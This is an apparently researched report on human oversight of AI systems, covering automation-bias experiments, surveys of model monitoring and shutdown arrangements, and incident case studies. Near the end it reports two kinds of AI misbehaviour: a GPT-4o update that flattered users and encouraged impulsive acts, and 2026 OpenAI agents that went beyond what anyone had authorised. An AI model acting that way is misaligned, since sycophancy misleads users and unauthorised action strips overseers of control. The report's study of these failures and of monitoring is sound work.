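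People followed biased advice more readily in a University of Washington experiment. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, four of whom had equal credentials. They were given neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions, and their choices tended to reflect the bias in them. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, so the experiment does not show how common such bias is in real hiring software. In both experiments, the model's bias affected the final decisions.

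### When people and models work well together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining the two tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

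Medical trials since then mostly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A later review by Wang and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, found an average benefit over clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, but the studies had substantial risks of bias.

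Figures from Chanda and colleagues suggest the same pattern. CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time on the 192 questions that three physicians rated, while assisted physicians were right 82.6% of the time across all the questions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

However, average accuracy does not fully measure a supervisor's value. A person who makes a few more small mistakes than the model may still be useful if they prevent a rare disaster, such as an agent emptying a customer's account. Most of these trials would not detect that benefit, because they count every error about equally.

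Supervision has also worked outside the laboratory. An article in The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice, and people who took control of autonomous cars in danger. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which the researchers checked whether physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also have been similar if physicians had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show how many of its errors they would have caught.

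### What changes how many errors people catch

The trials that planted errors put them in 30% to 50% of the cases where errors could appear. The hypothetical lender's reviewers face an error rate of 2% to 4%, and rare errors are probably harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in 100 did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but the result is another reason to plant errors among the reviewers' cases, since this makes errors less rare.

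Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts were affected as well as novices, and simple practice did not solve the problem. People also defer more to a model when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The lender could make checking easier by showing the payslip beside the income figure the model used.

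Explanations have helped less than their advocates hoped. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after they were given an explanation of the algorithm and used it for several rounds. An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as the citations may have done for CORA.

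The evidence on training is mixed. In the Pakistani trial, wrong advice still misled some physicians who had received 20 hours of training, but the trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that, in a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, those with more radiological training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but says the result needs confirmation in a larger group. Sterz and colleagues say that training and displaying a model's confidence have inconsistent benefits. They also cite evidence that, for some tasks, people are more accurate when they have to choose from a short list that the system proposes.

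Warnings about particular cases may be more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic-light-style signal, based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case signal. The signal would also mislead physicians if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

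The effects of pay and targets are harder to assess from these experiments. The Joint Research Centre rewarded performance in all its groups, so it could not measure the reward's effect. Gaube and colleagues expect productivity targets to undermine oversight when they reward people for accepting outputs quickly, which is plausible for a reviewer with 50 files to finish by evening.

Another possible remedy is for people to decide before they see the model's output. In the system that Everett and colleagues tested, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then combined the two assessments. Clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, so the trial is not strong evidence that the order matters. Deciding first would still give the lender a record of each reviewer's judgement, made before the model could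 influence it.

### Overriding one output and stopping a system

Almost all of these experiments test whether a person corrects a single output. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and distinguish it from systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and change the system. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical lead suspends the AI for a group of conditions.

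In the second decision, whether to suspend the model, a risk officer at the hypothetical lender sees a tally of errors rather than a persuasive recommendation about one applicant, so automation bias might be weaker. But fear of intervening needlessly might be much stronger, because a suspension affects every applicant. An experimenter could test this by showing risk staff several months of simulated reports, introducing a fault in some of them, and recording how long each person waited to intervene and how often they stopped a model that was working properly. Until more researchers run such experiments, results on single overrides are weak evidence about how people use a kill switch.

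Poor individual review can still prevent a justified shutdown, because the risk officer counts only the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong decisions when they decide before seeing the model's answer, but only 40% when they see it first. Among 391 decisions from a healthy model with a 2% error rate, reviewers who decide first would find about six errors. If the error rate doubled just as the lender began showing them the model's answers first, they would still find about six. The alarm, set at 13 errors, would almost certainly not go off, and the officer would have no reason to act.

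Some decisions to stop a system also have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an example from Langer and colleagues in which a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which may breach a limit set by the system's provider. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so the figures alone are weak evidence of bias. The overseer or a supervisor may have to decide whether to treat them as unfair. Researchers can't score the overseer's hits and false alarms until they define what counts as unfair.

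### Officials' doubts about human review

In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. Another version of the article names Iosco, the international body of securities regulators, instead of the Board. The officials want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

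In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board says that reviewing agents' decisions one by one does not scale, according to The Asian Banker. For agents it favours "human-in-command" oversight, in which people set limits on what an agent may do and software alerts them when the agent exceeds those limits. People and institutions remain accountable even if machines do most of the monitoring. Firms had raised similar concerns at meetings in late 2025. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around the results of whole systems.

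The experiments support the officials' doubts about case-by-case review, as does Green's argument that a promise of human review can legitimise a bad algorithm. They provide much less support for the proposed replacement, which they did not test. Making an executive accountable gives that person a reason to want good controls, but it doesn't detect wrong decisions. In *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, Devin, an individual respondent, points out that an AI monitor may fail in the same way as the AI it watches, and asks for evidence that such monitors work. The lender could give its reviewers and the software the same test by planting 40 known errors among 1,000 decisions and comparing their hits and false alarms.

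## Surveys and interviews on what organisations have in place

Researchers and trade bodies have mostly studied how common monitoring, escalation and stopping arrangements are across organisations by asking staff to describe their own employers. The results depend heavily on whom they asked and how they worded the questions, and one striking headline figure does not match the answers respondents gave.

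### How many teams monitor their models

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. Of these, 77% said they monitored systems in production: 47% with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. The other 23% did no monitoring.

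The researchers found 63 respondents through social media, mostly by sending direct messages on LinkedIn, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third lived in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten people or fewer, so the survey is a poor guide to large banks. People who agree to answer 25 questions about monitoring probably care more about it than those who don't respond.

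The 77% figure is a share of people, which can differ greatly from the share of models monitored. If the invented lender monitored only 60 of its 300 models, but each of its data scientists worked on at least one of those 60, they could all truthfully say that they monitored models in production. An earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which Naveed and colleagues cite, found that most models in production were not monitored, and this may be compatible with the 77% figure.

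Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it took to identify and fix a problem. The last column of the table applies the answers to the invented lender, whose faulty credit model makes 100 extra wrong decisions a day:

| Time to find and fix a problem | Share of respondents | Extra wrong decisions at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% | Under 100 |
| One to two days | 44% | 100 to 200 |
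| Three to five days | 23% | 300 to 500 |
| One week | 4% | 700 |
| More than a week | 12% | Over 700 |

These times probably understate how long silent failures take to detect. Respondents could report only on problems that somebody had found, and many of those were easy to see. Slow responses made up 25% of the problems they described, and infrastructure faults, such as overloaded servers, made up another 14%. Wrong or inaccurate outputs made up 38%. The lender's reviewers would need about eight days just to detect that the error rate had doubled, so a typical answer of one or two days suggests more obvious faults.

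### What teams record

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for NIST. They sorted what people monitor, or want to monitor, into six categories. The examples here are invented:

| Category | What it covers | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The error rate among re-checked decisions |
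| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Failed requests to supplier B |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | How often loan officers override the model |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Forged payslips sent to the income-checking agent |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the lender still has last year's logs |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether refusals push one district towards costlier lenders |

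Workshop participants had trouble collecting logs from systems that run across many machines and services. When a lender uses an agent, for example, the record of a single run may be split among the lender, the language model's supplier and a data supplier. Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline for normal performance.

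The workshops can't show how common these difficulties are. Rao and colleagues asked participants directly about gaps and barriers, took notes instead of recording the sessions, and did not report how many people shared each concern. Attendance is also uncertain, because they give a total of over 250, but the figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216.

The seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held give a more detailed picture of a few organisations. The researchers asked teams to describe real incidents and noted what information each team captured systematically:

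| Information | Sessions in which teams captured it (of seven) |
|---|---|
| Summaries of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Summaries of the inputs the model received | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Real-world outcomes, such as sales | 4 |
| Quality of the original source data | 2 |
| A map of how data flows to the model | 2 |
| Version of the rules that turn predictions into actions | 1 |

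The teams recorded more about the model than about the data that fed it. Yet in six of the seven sessions, participants described faults in the data, such as missing or outdated tables. One team discovered only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a configuration change in a system that supplied its data.

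The gaps often lay where one team's responsibility ended and another's began. Data engineers checked the tables they produced and machine-learning engineers checked predictions, but participants in four sessions said that missing measurements between these stages made alarms hard to judge. If the invented lender's data team checks only that supplier B's file has arrived, and its modelling team checks only the share of refusals, neither will notice that incomes are now given as monthly figures instead of annual ones.

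Findings differ on how much missing outcome labels matter. Workshop participants saw them as a problem, and teams in several focus groups struggled to capture outcomes. But in the survey by Naveed and colleagues, missing labels and other data problems together made up only 8% of the difficulties respondents described, while extra work and cost made up 40%. Only about a third of respondents answered that question, and many may also have monitored response times or server load, which can be tracked without outcome labels.

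### Why monitoring often comes late

Many models begin in a computational notebook, a document in which a data scientist runs code in small pieces and sees each result immediately. *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe about turning such prototypes into working systems. In a notebook, the developer can notice a strange table or an implausible average before running the next step. Nobody watches each step of an automated system, so engineers have to build checks that do the same job. Shome and colleagues call this deferred work "oversight debt".

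Ten of the 13 practitioners contributed to the findings on monitoring. Some had added logs and dashboards, and one team kept records that linked each prediction to its inputs. At another organisation, an alert went off when a model automatically approved fewer insurance claims than usual. Some teams programmed the system to stop when the data failed a check, to keep bad figures out of reports. For the claim under test, this counts as telemetry with an automatic intervention, in which no person needs to receive the signal first.

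Other teams had good reasons for recording less. One practitioner's team worked with client data so sensitive that they could not store any of it and had to rely on user feedback. The invented lender could not run its credit model without storing data, because it must be able to explain a disputed refusal.

The researchers recruited interviewees, 30% of whom worked in academia, through their own contacts and social media. Because the conversations varied, a practitioner who did not mention an alert may still have had one. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how organisations build monitoring, and why it may be missing, than of how many have it.

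### Who acts on a warning

None of the six NIST categories covers who receives a warning or what that person may do about it. Those matters appear among the open questions, where one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" and another asked who was responsible for putting incidents right. Some experienced people had no settled answer, though others at the same workshops may have had one.

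Leest and colleagues judged four of their seven groups to be at an early stage of monitoring, which they define as mostly manual work with basic tracking that teams rarely act on. Two of the four groups came from the same bank.

Teams also received warnings informally. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one practitioner, whose team heard from colleagues whenever an output looked wrong. Other teams might get an angry phone call. This is evidence that warnings can reach the right people without a written escalation path. However, this approach works only for faults that colleagues can see.

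Informal communication between teams can also break down without anyone noticing. One practitioner whom Shome and colleagues interviewed described developers who deliberately did not tell the operations team about some of their decisions, to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then introduced errors that did not stop the system, and the practitioner thought they could have cost close to millions of euros. The company later added automatic alerts.

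In *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025) collected descriptions of 20 AI systems in use. They found no standard role in charge of AI, though it was usually either the chief technology officer or the chief risk officer. Most of the practitioners they interviewed could name laws or industry standards they followed, but not any guidelines on good AI governance.

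### People who can change an output

Jorgensen and colleagues classified the 20 systems by whether a person could affect the final output:

| Human role | Systems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | A report on an older person's physical risk |
| Decides only when the system does not | 4 | An insurer's system that can reject simple claims by itself |
| Approves or rejects the output | 5 | A credit model whose recommendation loan staff review |
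| Does the main work with AI help | 7 | Software that flags abnormal chest X-rays |

All four systems in the first row were regulated, so a legal duty did not guarantee that a person would check each result. In the physical-risk system, a physiotherapist checks an animation of the patient's movements and can ask for a new recording, but nobody reviews the risk report that a second model produces from it.

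This classification covers overrides, and gives little information about whether anyone can suspend a faulty system. In one of the hospital examples, software gives each CT scan a priority score, and radiologists see the high-risk scans first. They write the final reports and can ignore the software's findings. But if the software began to give urgent scans low scores, those patients would wait longer, even if every report was correct, until somebody noticed the delays and turned off the ranking.

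The researchers sent more than 80 invitations to gather these 20 cases, and organisations with weak arrangements could decline. The practitioners also approved the final descriptions of their systems. The collection shows a range of arrangements, but the proportions in the table don't represent AI systems in general.

### The "72% of banks" figure

For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals, most of them senior, in April 2026 and asked, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" Of the respondents, 37.83% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34.35% chose protocols for a model kill switch. The rest chose customer remediation or preparedness for adversarial attacks.

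American Banker reported this result under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which the survey doesn't support. Respondents had to pick the weakest of four areas, and the published shares add up to 100%, so they seem to have had no way to say that their bank was well prepared in all of them. A banker whose employer had a kill switch and tested it every year could still have chosen it as the weakest area, while another whose bank had no kill switch could have chosen regulatory reporting because that was even worse. The answers are therefore consistent with every bank having a kill switch or with none having one.

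The headline also presents 230 people as 230 banks, though some may have worked for the same bank. American Banker describes the question correctly further down in the article, but the error had already appeared in the press release of 28 May, in which Wolters Kluwer (2026) said that 34.35% of respondents reported that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

Wolters Kluwer makes a similar mistake about agents. It asked bankers where agents created the greatest risk through automation without enough human control, and 12.61% chose "No deployment yet". From this, the report concludes that the vast majority of banks already use agents in important customer-facing work or plan to. But a banker whose employer had no agents might well have answered by naming lending or debt collection.

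Of the survey's four areas, more of these bankers worried about stopping a model or reporting its failure than about compensating customers or resisting attacks. That gives a bank's risk function reason to examine its own arrangements for stopping a model. To learn how many banks have such arrangements, researchers would need to ask, for each bank, whether a named person may stop a particular model, whether that person has the technical access to do so, and when they last tested that access.

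### How many people know how to stop an AI system

ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports answers from more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and new technology. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% did not know. According to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer.

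IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of respondents in the same poll did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system. ISACA (2026) published separate results for Europe, where 59% of respondents did not know how fast they could stop a system and 21% said it would take half an hour or less.

A person who doesn't know of any arrangement for stopping a model may still work for an organisation that has one. At the invented lender, a privacy specialist might not know how to stop the credit model, while the duty risk officer could do it in a minute. The headline of SecurityBrief UK's report on the 681 European respondents, *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026), equates not knowing of a plan with not having one.

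The ignorance is still worrying if it includes the people who would respond to an incident. A shutdown procedure is little use if the security analyst who discovers an attack doesn't know whom to call. Breaking the results down by job would help separate this problem from the harmless ignorance of staff who would never be involved.

Most respondents who gave a time said an hour or less, but they may have been too optimistic if they didn't allow for obstacles that a drill would reveal. ISACA also asked only about security incidents. An organisation that can cut off a hacked chatbot within minutes may have no agreed way to suspend a credit model whose error rate has slowly doubled, because nobody has decided how much evidence would justify suspending it.

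ISACA's newsletter published a comment on the poll that contrasts an acceptable-use policy with what an incident requires: clear ownership, escalation paths, authority to decide, fallbacks and tested procedures. This is close to the claim under test, but it is an expert's interpretation. The poll's figures do not show that organisations with these measures handled incidents better.

### Whether reported arrangements work

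Leest and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what practitioners reported and did not compare it with the teams' dashboards, alert settings or incident records. People can describe their arrangements honestly and still be wrong about how those arrangements work. For example, if nobody on a team has opened an alert for months, its members might truthfully tell a researcher that the alert exists without knowing that it has stopped working.

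Even accurate answers can't show that monitoring reduces harm. About 75% of the practitioners who told Naveed and colleagues that they monitored their systems had encountered problems in production, compared with just under half of those who did not monitor. Teams that monitor probably find more of the faults they have, and some may have started only after something went wrong. They may also run larger systems with more that can fail, so the difference doesn't show that monitoring causes problems.

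Jorgensen and colleagues likewise say that their 20 cases cannot show whether human oversight is effective. To find out, researchers would need to measure harm the same way in organisations with and without a given oversight arrangement. A firm with many models could also make this comparison among its own models. The invented lender, for example, could give the risk officer the power to suspend 150 of its 300 models, chosen at random, six months before extending that power to the rest. Reviewers would re-check equal samples of decisions from both groups, so that closer attention to one group did not make it look worse. If faults in the first group lasted as long and produced as many wrong decisions as those in the second, the new power would have made little difference.

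## Cases in which warnings were or were not acted on

Accounts of real incidents show where particular warnings went, sometimes minute by minute, whereas survey answers describe where people expect warnings to go. Published accounts of six incidents between 2012 and 2026 are detailed enough to establish, at least in part, what the organisation recorded, who received it, who could act on it and how long each step took. People involved in the incidents wrote or helped to write four of the six accounts, so much of the detail is what they chose to disclose.

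### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The program followed rules written by programmers rather than a learned model, but the case is relevant to the oversight of models because Knight had an early warning and a monitoring screen, and neither led anyone to stop the program in time.

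The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, investigated Knight Capital. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new code on eight servers missed one. That server still held an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The morning's orders switched the routine on. It could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders for customer requests that were already complete.

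The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., when an internal system at Knight began sending a group of staff automated e-mails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody used them to find the cause after the market opened either.

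The second warning appeared on a screen when the market opened, where senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The screen didn't display the limit, so a viewer had to know it already. It also raised no automatic alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The limit was not connected to the router, which went on trading. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning. The firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups but had not applied such a control here.

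Technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old routine on those servers too and made the problem worse. The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its order does not describe anyone who wanted to stop the router but lacked permission. Staff seem to have needed an instruction to stop first and investigate afterwards, and later European rules on kill functions are partly meant to ensure this. The final loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so even a short discussion would have been expensive.

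Knight had written procedures for reviewing its controls, carried out periodic reviews and held a certificate signed by its chief executive. But the SEC found that staff disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. In its first review, the firm mostly listed its controls and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, but not that it complied. The SEC accepted that this omission was an unintentional drafting error. Knight's checking was close to the kind that Power describes.

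But the order also supports the document-first view. The SEC judged that a written rule requiring a second technician to check each installation could have prevented the event. Knight had such procedures for other groups but not for this router. The firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices. Knight changed the controls on that system but did not ask whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

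Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The SEC wrote the order to establish that the firm had broken a particular rule, so the order concentrates on missing controls. It does not report how many automated e-mails the same staff received on ordinary days. If they received hundreds of harmless ones each week, their failure to notice 97 more would be easier to understand, and telling them to read every message would not have been a realistic remedy.

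### A sepsis model at the University of Michigan, April 2020

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors try to treat early. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, to warn staff about patients who might have it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting too many.

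Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the hospital's governing committee for clinical AI, which one of them chairs, took the model out of use. They blame drift during the pandemic, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, the condition the model was supposed to predict, because COVID-19 patients have fevers without having bacterial sepsis.

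Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. They applied the same alert threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day:

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
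| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was slightly lower than usual because the hospitals were emptying, but the share of patients with an alert had already begun to rise. A monitor that tracked only the number of alerts would not yet have detected the change.

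The two papers differ on whether the extra alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, but they note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may have deserved an alert. They add that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan is an author of both papers, so the accounts are not independent. Neither paper reports what happened to patients after the pause. The case is therefore good evidence that the hospital could stop a model, but weak evidence that stopping it was right.

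The warning came from people who used the model, and neither account mentions an automatic monitor that raised the alarm first. The warning led to action because nurses could complain to a committee that had the authority to act. The committee acted within a month of the first COVID-19 admission, but how long it took after the first complaint is unknown because neither paper gives dates for the complaints.

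Nurses noticed the excess alerts because each one interrupted their work, but it would have been much harder for them to notice patients for whom no alert appeared. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes a separate University of Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Because a missed case produces no alert for staff to complain about, a hospital can find it only by comparing the model's warnings with later diagnoses.

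Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend both reports from clinicians and technical monitoring by the governance team. They also want the team to tell clinicians that it has noted a concern and, where appropriate, what it has done. The proposal is modest but probably important, because people who never hear back may stop reporting. At the hypothetical lender, a loan officer who reports strange refusals three times without an answer might not report another.

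### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a language model that people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three sources of evidence that the company had before it released a model update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some expert testers who talked with the model indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some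 were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

OpenAI had telemetry, and the warning reached people with the authority to delay the release. They discussed whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions, and chose to release it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's measurements helped to mislead it. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for sycophancy, so no such result could stop a release. The update's training had rewarded the model partly for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI also looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in these tests, so the test users' approval was less independent of the training than it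 may have appeared.

After the release, the company reacted much faster:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it and started two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as it should |
| Late that night | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, to reduce the effect |
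| Monday 28 April | Began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI used a quick partial measure while it prepared the slower full one, much as the lender's risk officer might send one supplier's applicants to staff before suspending the credit model. The rollback could not undo the conversations people had already had, and OpenAI did not publish how many people received the update.

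OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality problems, can block a release, even if the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. It did not say who can block a release, so an outsider can't tell whether worried testers now have more power or are only listened to more closely.

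OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it has not reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. This makes it hard to judge whether the company should have acted on their doubts about this one. Those doubts carried little information if testers had doubts about every update, but the release was much harder to justify if they had never objected before. A firm can measure how informative testers' doubts are by recording each tester's verdict before a release and comparing it with what happens afterwards.

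### Anthropic's three faults, August and September 2025

OpenAI's update changed the model itself. In the late summer of 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers because of faults in the systems that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these details:

| Fault | Start | Effect | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Fix released from 4 September and complete on Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
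| A wrong setting corrupted answers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, or obvious errors in computer code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, mishandled the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out; confirmed for Claude Haiku 3.5 | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

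Anthropic gives two possible starting dates for the third fault, but its origin was older. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the system sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a temporary workaround. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had been hiding a second, deeper fault, which then began to affect users.

Users started to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped the same day, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic says it had no clear way to link complaints to its recent changes.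 A dated list of changes might have helped, but because there were three faults on several kinds of hardware, it could also have led investigators to the wrong change.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 90% of them correctly, but only 50% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. With 16% misdirected, the score would fall by more than six points, which would be hard to miss. But the 16% rate lasted for only an hour, so the evaluation would have had to run during that hour and on the same servers that customers used. Anthropic ran evaluations regularly and has since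 promised to run them continuously on its live systems.

An overall percentage also did not show how unevenly users were affected. During the first fault, about 30% of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later requests in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Some people therefore received a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints seem contradictory.

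Privacy controls slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The controls worked as intended, and removing them would have exposed many private conversations to find a few useful ones. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating users' feedback without weakening their privacy.

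Nothing in the account suggests that engineers had to wait for permission to act. The delay came from having to discover the fault and find its cause. They took 30 days to release the first fix for the misdirected requests, and another 12 to finish installing it on Anthropic's own platform. In one case they acted on quite weak evidence, rolling back the change on Sonnet 4 too, as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the compiler fault there.

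Customers received a fuller explanation later still. On 12 September, Anthropic said on its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and taken steps to address each one. It closed the incident on 17 September, the day it published the post-mortem.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In two further cases, OpenAI agents went beyond what anyone had authorised them to do. One occurred during a small trial that OpenAI was watching, and the company paused the trial. OpenAI discovered the other almost two months afterwards, and the affected organisation did not find it.

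OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a trial of a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI let a limited number of its own staff use the model under monitoring. They observed behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not covered, and OpenAI paused access. It used the incidents to build new evaluations, trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

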